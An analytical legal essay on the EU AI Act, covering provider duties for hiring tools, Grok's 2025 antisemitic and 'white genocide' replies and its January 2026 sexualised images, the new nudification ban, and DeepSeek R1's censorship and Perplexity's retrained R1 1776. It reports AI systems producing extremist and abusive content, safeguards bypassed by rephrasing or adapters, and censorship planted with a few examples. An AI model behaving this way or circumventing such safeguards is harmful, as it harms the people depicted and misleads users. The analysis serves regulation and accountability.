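The developer keeps its duties for the model when the company in the original case becomes the provider of the hiring tool. Article 53, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces, requires developers to document how they trained, tested and evaluated a general-purpose model, and to give regulators that documentation on request. They must also give information to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. These duties have applied since August 2025, whether or not anybody uses the model for hiring.

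Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) notes an exception for free and open-source models, unless they pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. A company that builds its hiring tool on an open-weight model may therefore receive less documentation than if it had used a closed model, although it can examine the weights itself.

Article 25(2) also requires the initial provider to cooperate with the new one, and the 2026 amendment made this duty more specific. The initial provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. A company renting access to a model needs this kind of help. But the developer does not have to give any of it if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk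 one, and the company may then have all the duties of a provider with little help in meeting them.

Article 25(4) may restore some of that help. It requires the supplier of a model or other component in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and assistance the provider needs. Article 25(4) has no opt-out for a developer that forbade high-risk uses, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether such a developer could still owe help under it. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. Read literally, it therefore requires the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model to sign an agreement with a company that may have downloaded the model without the developer's knowledge, which seems hard to do in practice.

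The company does not seem to have a direct duty to tell the developer what it has done. A developer that hosts its model might notice thousands of CVs passing through one account, but Schnurr thinks it may be impossible for a developer with many customers to monitor every use. Liability law, rather than these duties, determines whether a wrongly rejected candidate receives compensation.

### When an exclusion in the terms of service fails

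So far the developer has clearly ruled out hiring, but many developers advertise their general systems for HR and recruitment, as DLA Piper observes. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines covers providers whose documents present a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The general system would then be high-risk from the start, with the developer as its provider. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the developer's examples or advertising promoted it. The developer would have to set clear, concrete limits and state them consistently across all its materials.

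DLA Piper reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks that developers may find it hard to rebut.

Paragraph 12 also undermines the basis for treating the company as a provider. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If the assistant was high-risk all along, the company did not make it so and may remain a deployer, unless it substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it (Article 25(1)(a)). The word "classified" leaves room for a dispute, because providers classify their own systems first. A developer that wrongly treated its assistant as low-risk could argue that nobody had classified it as high-risk and that the company is therefore the provider. Market surveillance authorities can correct a wrong classification under Article 80, but the draft does not explain which firm would be the provider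 in the meantime.

The table shows the likely results if a company uses a general system to rank CVs and paragraph 12 stays in the final guidelines.

| How the developer presents its system | Likely provider | Developer's duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) |
|---|---|---|
| For one low-risk use, such as customer service, with no ban on high-risk changes | The company | Yes |
| For general use, with a clear exclusion of high-risk uses in all materials | The company | No |
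| For general use, with hiring excluded in the terms but promoted in advertising | The developer; also the company, for its own tool, if it rebrands or substantially modifies the system | Doubtful, because the exclusion may not be clear enough to count |
| For general use, with no exclusion | The developer; also the company, for its own tool, if it rebrands or substantially modifies the system | Yes, if the company becomes a provider |

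### Whether too many deployers become providers

One objection to a low threshold is that it would turn many ordinary employers and schools into providers. Schnurr describes university teachers who use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand against them. Evaluating learning outcomes is a high-risk use under Annex III. If drafting a sample solution is closely enough connected to that evaluation, the university has the same duties as a company that sells automated grading. Schnurr argues that this could defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk, since general systems exist to serve many purposes.

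Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the paper's series, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft sells a general assistant, Copilot, and a low threshold would make that product less attractive to employers. The objection is still a good one, because few HR departments are equipped to carry out a conformity assessment or would expect to need one before asking an assistant to compare two CVs.

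One argument for a low threshold is that an applicant loses the same job whether the ranking came from a specialised product or an improvised prompt. The European Commission justifies strict rules for hiring because hiring controls entry to the labour market and employers have more power and information than applicants. The exemptions in Article 6(3) would also remove many minor uses from the high-risk category. However, DLA Piper notes that a provider relying on an exemption still has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Many small firms seem unlikely to do this because a recruiter asked an assistant to tabulate applicants' degrees.

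Paragraph 12 would ease the burden on employers by making a few developers the providers instead of thousands of their customers. Developers can spread the cost of compliance, but they do not know each employer's criteria or applicants, which affect the fairness of a ranking as much as the model does. They can also avoid becoming providers by firmly excluding high-risk uses in everything they publish, and many probably will. The duties would then return to the employers, who would have no right under Article 25(2) to the developers' cooperation.

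## Grok, its system prompt and the EU ban on sexual deepfakes

Disputes over hiring tools arise because one firm trains the model and another gives it a purpose, but Elon Musk's company xAI trains the model behind its chatbot Grok, writes the system prompt and runs the service. Since March 2025 it has also owned X, the social network where Grok replies in public to anyone who tags it. Yet when Grok caused two scandals in 2025, xAI blamed the instructions both times, and the second time also said the underlying model was not at fault.

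### "White genocide" in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" of South Africa's white farmers in replies to unrelated questions, such as ones about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's return to the name HBO Max. Musk had often promoted this idea, which a South African court had dismissed as imaginary a few months earlier.

xAI explained the next day that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, broke company policy and bypassed the usual review. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to recite what it presented as its instructions, including an order to reflect the "white genocide" narrative in replies "even if the query is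 unrelated". That would fit what Grok did, but chatbots can invent instructions when users ask for them, so the text is weak evidence.

It was xAI's second such explanation that year. In February a co-founder had blamed an employee for a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also promised that no employee could change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. No regulator seems to have opened a formal case over the May replies.

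### Praise for Hitler in July 2025

On 6 July xAI added a sentence to Grok's published prompt that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Two days later Grok was posting antisemitic replies. It named Adolf Hitler as the best historical figure to deal with "anti-white hate", called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts, removed the new sentence and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

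When xAI apologised on 12 July, it gave a different cause. It said that an update late on 7 July to the software that feeds the bot had restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI traced the problem to three passages by removing parts of the instructions and testing again. These passages told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, according to xAI, Grok echoed extremist views already present in a thread. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". It deleted the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

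The historian Angus Johnston disputed this account, noting that in one widely shared thread Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself and continued while users objected. The account also exposed a weakness in the May reforms. If old instructions could return through a software update, anyone who checked the published prompt that week would probably not have seen all of Grok's instructions.

Governments reacted more than in May, though mostly to insults against politicians. A Turkish court blocked Grok posts that insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission. The Commission contacted X but did not open proceedings over the posts at that time. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors added Grok to an existing investigation of X after Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection.

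### Whether the prompt is a defence

xAI cannot shift responsibility to someone else by blaming the prompt, because it wrote the prompt, loaded it and could replace it within hours. Blaming an employee does not help much either, because employers generally answer for what their staff do at work. If an employee can bypass review at three in the morning, that is also evidence that the review was weak.

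xAI's claim about what caused the replies goes further than its tests did. xAI ran only half of the swap test, changing the prompt but not the model. If the replies stopped when the three passages were removed, those passages were part of the cause. But none of them mentions Hitler or Jews, and the weights are an obvious candidate for what turned "be engaging" and "match the tone" into praise for Hitler. Samway and colleagues found that models differ in how much a prompt changes their behavior, so to rule out the weights, xAI would have needed to give other models the same instructions and threads. xAI's explanation fits the May incident better. If the changed prompt did order Grok to raise "white genocide" everywhere, most models trained to follow instructions would probably have done something similar.

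Whether the fault lies in the prompt or the model matters a great deal for the repair, because a company can correct a prompt far faster than it can retrain a model. It also matters to businesses that rent Grok and supply their own prompts, since they need to know whether they have the same fault. It matters much less for deciding who should answer for posts on X.

### Sexualised images in January 2026

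In late December 2025, users of X started asking Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how a picture and a few words were enough to undress children or put them in sexualised poses, and puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Its source, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, was a little more cautious. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made in eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate rests on about 100 images in the sample, so its margin of error is about a fifth either way, but even the low end is about 1,700 images a day. Some of these images may fall outside the legal definition of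 abuse material.

The news site Ars Technica reported in January that xAI's published prompt for Grok included an instruction to assume good intent and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage. It is unclear whether the image feature on X used the same text. Musk placed responsibility on users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts, but in most of the requests that caused the outcry, people had typed what they wanted in plain words under a photograph.

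On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in public replies. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. They wrote in early February that it had still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests.

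By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and several authorities were investigating. The British media regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January, California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. In February French police searched X's Paris offices, and the British and Irish data protection authorities began inquiries.

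The Commission's case under the Digital Services Act concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to a very large platform. The Commission therefore treats the decision to deploy the model as X's own, whatever caused a particular image. More than ten months later, the case still appears to be open. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, sees it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

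### What the ban covers

By then the European Union had also amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties and added two practices to Article 5, the list of uses that the Act bans outright. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, almost a year after the images appeared on X, so no authority can use them to punish xAI for those images.

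Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows the intimate parts of an identifiable person, or the person in sexually explicit activity, when that person has not explicitly consented to the material being generated or manipulated. Recital 12, in the explanatory preamble, sets out the limits in detail.

| Material made without the person's consent | Covered by point (ba)? |
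|---|---|
| A realistic image of an identifiable adult with intimate parts exposed | Yes |
| A realistic image of the same adult in swimwear that covers those parts | No |
| A realistic image with an absurd background | Yes, because only the depiction of the person has to be realistic |
| A cartoon, or a physically impossible body | No |
| An existing nude photograph with better contrast or a new background | No |
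| An existing nude photograph altered to expose more | Yes |

The swimwear row matters because many of the January requests to Grok asked for bikinis, and the ban does not cover an image of a woman in an ordinary bikini, no matter how degrading she finds it. She may still have a claim under national privacy or image-rights law, which the regulation leaves in place.

Point (bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as defined in the EU's 2011 directive on the subject. The ban covers wholly synthetic material and applies regardless of consent. It does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, for example for police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies.

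### When a provider or deployer is in breach

A company does not break the law merely because its model could make such an image. Paragraph 1a of Article 5 gives two situations in which a provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service. One is that producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose. The other has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome;
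- a user can get that outcome without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

The quoted list covers the model's weights and most of what surrounds them. Training and architecture shape the model itself, a system prompt is surely part of a system's design, and an edit button under every photograph is a user-facing functionality. It therefore doesn't help a provider to show that the fault lay in one layer rather than another. The list comes close to answering xAI's July 2025 argument in statute, though only for sexual images.

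The European Union lists possible safeguards in recital 12. Data cleaning and refusal training affect the model's weights, while safe prompt design, output controls, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and procedures for handling reports operate outside the weights. The provider may choose among them, but its measures must suit the particular system, match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

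The law is less clear about how well these safeguards must work. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but under the recital they need only "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, which is easier. Courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it, so a provider that relies on the recital's weaker wording is taking a risk.

"Reproducible" has no definition. Suppose a filter misses one forbidden request in 500. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one image (1 − 0.998^500). A service that receives a million such requests a day would produce about 2,000 images. A user may see a rare accident, but a regulator looking at the whole service would see it happen every day. The regulator's view seems better suited to a ban that responds to abuse "at scale", as the preamble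 puts it.

A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system with the aim of making the banned material. Accidental results do not count, and neither does lawful use of a badly protected system. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so it does not cover a pupil who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph. Criminal law has to deal with private users like this. The Swedish commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026) takes the ban to cover private individuals too, but that does not fit the definition. Most people who sent Grok requests in January were presumably private users, so even if the ban had been in force, the AI Act would have applied to the company but to few of its customers.

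### The rule applied to four actors

Suppose a company runs a public photo-editing website with no filters, and anyone who uploads a portrait and asks for a nude version gets one, although the terms of service forbid it. The company is in breach because the result is foreseeable, repeatable and requires no technical change to the system. This holds even if the company shows that nudity is not the site's intended purpose, which it probably can if its advertising does not promote that use. Usage restrictions are among the listed safeguards, but a rule that nobody enforces could hardly be adequate on its own. Nobody has to prove that a victim exists, since the breach lies in offering the system. A developer that consistently excludes hiring from the permitted uses of its system may avoid a provider's duties for that use, but excluding nude images does little unless the system also prevents them.

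If the website rents its model from another firm, the website is the provider of the editing system. The model's developer has to meet the test for any system it offers itself. Recital 12 also sets higher expectations for providers that keep effective control through a platform or web interface, which could include tracking misuse and having methods for reporting it. xAI has that kind of control over Grok. If the same episode happened today, the dispute would be about whether xAI's filters were adequate, and the results Reuters obtained in February would make it harder for the company to argue that they were.

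It is harder to tell whether the ban covers a developer that publishes an open-weight image model trained to refuse such requests. The ban applies to AI systems, and a weight file alone may be only a model. Alexandersson thinks it far from obvious that the ban covers distributing only the weights. He also notes that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not extend to practices banned by Article 5. The legislators mentioned open-source releases when discussing corrective measures in Recital 12, so they evidently expected the ban to cover some of these releases, most plausibly those that come with ready-to-run software.

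If the release does count as a system, much depends on the words "without significant technical modification". Under recital 12, the assessment of safeguards takes account of reasonably foreseeable circumvention that needs no such modification. A model that refuses a direct request but complies when the user rephrases it would therefore be judged poorly. A model that complies only after someone has retrained it would probably pass if retraining is a significant modification, which the regulation does not settle. Retraining changes the weights, which sounds significant, but it can be cheap, and downloading an adapter that someone else has trained takes little skill.

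On a strict reading, such adapters would put almost every capable open-weight image model in breach, because further training can remove the refusals a developer has trained into a model. Developers would have to remove the ability itself, for instance by cleaning the training data. But recital 12 also states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, and it makes the assessment of corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system. The lenient reading therefore seems more likely to prevail. Under that reading, the developer must do what is possible at release and respond to known misuse afterwards, perhaps with a corrected version, although it cannot recall copies already in circulation.

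The Act defines placing on the market as the first time a provider makes a system available in the EU, so a developer that published its weights before 2 December 2026 could argue that it had done this before the ban applied. A hosting company that offers the model as a service today could not easily make that argument about its own service.

Many open models will undress a person in response to a plain request, so nobody has to decide what counts as a significant modification. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on the repository did this to a picture of a woman. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than the nine.

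The fine-tuner that sells a nudifying tool has the weakest case. It takes a lawful open-weight model, trains it on nude photographs and sells access under its own brand. The tool's intended purpose is to produce banned material, so the quality of its filters is irrelevant. The fine-tuner is the provider even if it gives the tool away. The original developer does not share that purpose just because the tool uses its weights. Only a version limited to images of people who consent could be lawful, and under recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

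A company can breach the ban without fine-tuning a model. A site that puts an unchanged model behind a button marked "undress" offers a system with the same intended purpose as a site that retrained the model, and both are providers of a banned system. As with the hiring tool, what the company offers matters more than whether it altered θ. The exception may be a fine-tuner that publishes only an adapter and leaves buyers to combine it with a model. An adapter is not clearly an AI system, so its maker could argue that it never placed an AI system on the market. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ask the EU to make the ban cover the misuse of open-weight models.

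The last actor is a professional user who bypasses a filter. If an employee of an advertising agency gets round the safeguards of a well-protected hosted service to make a nude image of a politician for a campaign, the agency is in breach as a deployer because it is using the system under its own authority for a banned purpose. Recital 12 expressly includes deployers that circumvent preventive measures.

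Whether the provider also broke the ban depends on its safeguards. If they were state of the art, the provider is probably not in breach, but it has to respond once it learns of the agency's method. If they were poor, both companies have broken the ban, because the provider should have foreseen the misuse. If the agency had asked for a picture of a clothed politician and accidentally received a nude one, the agency would not have breached Article 5, but the provider still might have.

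### Who enforces the ban

A breach can cost up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. People can complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The final version will not bind the courts, and neither do the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices.

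Most cases will go to national authorities, but the AI Office, a department of the Commission, has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group, and of systems built into a very large online platform. Grok on X appears to qualify on both grounds because xAI is the developer, provider and platform owner, so the company would face a single EU regulator instead of twenty-seven national ones. For systems built into such platforms, the regulation makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point, so a future case about Grok would probably begin much as the one opened in January did.

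Small nudifying services face less risk from the ban for now. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned shortly before the ban took effect that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. A day after it took effect, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

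The Commission has sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading. These companies control services through which many users find the tools, though they did not build them. Other websites can also lead users to the tools. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of eight members were online. For 22 members, the researchers found "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudifying tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. Because a gateway page contains no AI system of its own, its owner is not the tool's provider, and is a deployer only if they use the tool.

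## DeepSeek R1 and the American version retrained to drop Chinese censorship

A company that fine-tunes a model into a nudifying tool and sells it is responsible because of the tool's purpose. The AI Act applies a different test to a company that retrains a general-purpose model and releases the result as another general-purpose model. The best-known example involves political censorship. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When asked about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, R1 typically refuses to answer or repeats the Chinese government's position. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a copy of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer such questions. DeepSeek's licence allowed this.

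### Two governments' rules on political content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. As Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. Companies must prevent illegal content by screening it and by retraining their models, which changes the models' weights.

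The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not govern an American company that runs R1 on its own computers, but any censorship DeepSeek trained into the weights still reaches that company's users.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. In Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o never did. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology is not the only cause. ChatGLM, a Chinese model that predates the Measures, refused only 10% of the time. Pan and Xu warn that the results don't prove that the regulation caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate.

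The American rule, Executive Order 14319, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, issued on 23 July 2025, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful when users seek facts. They must also be ideologically neutral, without favouring what the order calls dogmas, its main example being diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

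The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, agencies must ask vendors for basic documents such as the acceptable use policy, and may ask about post-training and modifications by third parties. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff about the two principles in an acquisition letter. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance does not ban any particular model. The legal affairs site Lawfare criticises the guidance for letting vendors assess themselves and for being lenient on existing contracts.

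Disclosing a system prompt works well when the slant is in the prompt, as it was when Grok brought up "white genocide". It would reveal almost nothing about R1, which DeepSeek recommends running without a system prompt. An agency could ask Perplexity how it modified R1, but would probably learn little from Perplexity about DeepSeek's own training. OMB recognises this problem for resellers. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes its warning that what an agency can learn through a third party depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

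### How much of the censorship is in the weights

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines how R1 behaves away from DeepSeek's website, using 10,030 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China. The set includes only prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not flag as harmful, so it shows what the censorship looks like but not how common it is. In 97% of cases R1 skipped its reasoning and produced a stock statement favourable to China, and in the rest it refused outright.

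A second set of questions is better evidence of how often R1 censors its answers. The researchers had another model write 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, and in 66 of those categories R1 censored its answer to every question. Yet they found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek therefore probably trained R1 to respond in a fixed way to certain questions, rather than simply keeping the facts out of its training data.

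Other censorship comes from the software around the model. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues decrypted the traffic between a browser and DeepSeek's chat site, which was then running V3, a general model related to R1. For their 2026 paper, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, they asked 80 sensitive questions five times each. Filters outside the model blocked 35% of the questions at least once in English, and 38% in Chinese. Some blocks came before the model had written anything. In others, the browser received most of an answer before the site replaced it with an error message. For example, the model answered "Who is the leader of China?" normally, but the filter regularly removed the answer because it contained Xi Jinping's name.

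Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to R1 on DeepSeek's own service, to R1 hosted by Amazon and to several other models, then measured how far each model's answers differed from the rest. R1 on DeepSeek's service stood out in every category, while the Amazon-hosted copy did not. Neither stood out on 100 questions about American politics.

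This is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, which found heavy censorship in the weights themselves. The two teams used different questions and measures, and a host can change a model's behaviour through its settings. A stock answer might count as censored in one study without being unusual enough to stand out in the other. Both studies support the conclusion that DeepSeek's service adds censorship of its own, but it is less certain how much remains when someone else runs the model. Separating the service's censorship from the model's would require testing the same version of R1 on DeepSeek's service and on another host, with the same questions and scoring.

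US government tests also found a pro-Beijing slant. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That ratio makes the rates sound higher than they were. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek's V3.1 at 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese. That December CAISI called R1-0528, an updated R1, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. On a larger set of questions, R1-0528's answers in Chinese agreed with roughly a quarter of the party's talking points. CAISI has a stake in the comparison, since its September announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Its May 2026 report on the newer DeepSeek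 V4 Pro covers only capability and cost.

Academic tests of newer models show larger gaps. *InfoOps Bench*, a test of whether models will help with influence operations, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The paper attributes part of the difference to filtering by the provider. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a DeepSeek model refused 90.3% of English requests about China and 11.1% of comparable requests about other countries.

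Both tests used requests chosen for their sensitivity. In ordinary business use, the effect is usually tiny, though it can appear in unexpected places. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) counted 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese providers. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi, so a rule about political leaders would have blocked an analyst who wanted the company's accounts.

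### What Perplexity changed

Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored and built a system to detect censored answers in several languages. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes how Perplexity used that system to gather 40,000 prompts, paired them with factual answers and reasoning, and trained R1 on them. Perplexity did not disclose exactly where the answers came from, although those answers determined what the new model would present as true about Taiwan or Tiananmen.

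Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" on the model card for R1 1776. The company tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using human and AI judges, and found that it no longer evaded them. The model's scores in mathematics and reasoning matched R1's.

Naseh and colleagues confirmed the first result, finding that R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 prompts. They also compared its answers to 600 of the prompts with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. One AI judge rated the original's answers more factual in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. This comparison is moderate evidence at best, because AI judges make mistakes and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with a method of their own. Still, a model can get a subject wrong after it stops censoring it. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident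 Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. After quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, the model refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, none of which it refused at full precision.

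A plausible but unproven explanation is that rounding undid Perplexity's fine-tuning. Suppose the compressed format allows only steps of 0.01, and fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.031 to 0.034. Both values round to 0.03, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without fine-tuning. If this happens to enough weights, the old behaviour could return.

An engineer at Perplexity told the researchers that the company had been serving the compressed version to customers. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's service and saw no censorship, perhaps because they tested the full-size model or ran their tests after the fix. Any refusals that customers saw before the fix originated with DeepSeek, but Perplexity had promised to remove the censorship, chose to serve the compressed version and had checked a different one.

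### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

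A standard approximation makes it possible to apply this test to R1 1776. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek built it on V3's base model, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report on V3. At about 6 operations per parameter per token, that training took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek also reports using about 2.66 million chip-hours for this training, which implies about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. That is a realistic rate, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision. R1's own later training would raise the total number of operations a little.

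Perplexity used an estimated 80 million tokens of text, assuming that each of its 40,000 prompts came to 2,000 tokens with its answer and that the model saw each once.

| Training or threshold | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| One-third threshold | 4.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Perplexity's tuning, at 2,000 tokens per prompt and one pass | 80 million | 1.8 × 10^19 |
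| Perplexity's tuning, at 20,000 tokens per prompt and three passes | 2.4 billion | 5.3 × 10^20 |

Perplexity used about 60,000 times less computing power than the threshold on the first assumption, and about 2,000 times less on the second. So even if the token count is badly wrong, under the guidelines Perplexity would not normally become the provider of R1 1776 as a general-purpose model, although it released the model under its own name.

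If a modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of a fixed figure. For most models the figure is 10^23 operations, the level above which the European Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22. For models with systemic risk the figure is 10^25. Using the fixed figure for R1 would give a threshold about 33 times lower than the one based on its actual compute, but Perplexity's tuning would still be far below it. The fixed figures are roughly the minimum for each class of model, so a modifier rarely benefits from not knowing the original compute.

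If Perplexity crossed the threshold, it would have to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data would need to cover only the data it added. Releasing the model as open source would remove most of the documentation duties, but Perplexity would still need the policy and the summary. The summary would have to describe the data Perplexity used to replace the censored answers. Perplexity might not have to publish it until 2 August 2027, the compliance deadline for models released before 2 August 2025.

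A company that modifies a model with systemic risk enough to cross the threshold for such models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and notify the European Commission. R1's estimated compute is below the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

The guidelines also leave some doubt about who counts as the modifier. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's interface, the answer may depend on who controls the weights, usually the developer. That doubt doesn't arise for R1 1776, because Perplexity had the full weights.

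### A test of cost or of behaviour

In the calculation for R1, the number of active parameters appears on both sides and cancels out, so the result depends only on whether the fine-tuner trained on a third as many tokens as the original developer. That comparison measures how much compute the retraining used, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changed.

Adding censorship can take as little training as removing it. In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of those answers, the model censored 191 of 200 test questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, but some of the censorship spread to other Chinese subjects. A company that did this to a much larger model would also be far below the one-third threshold.

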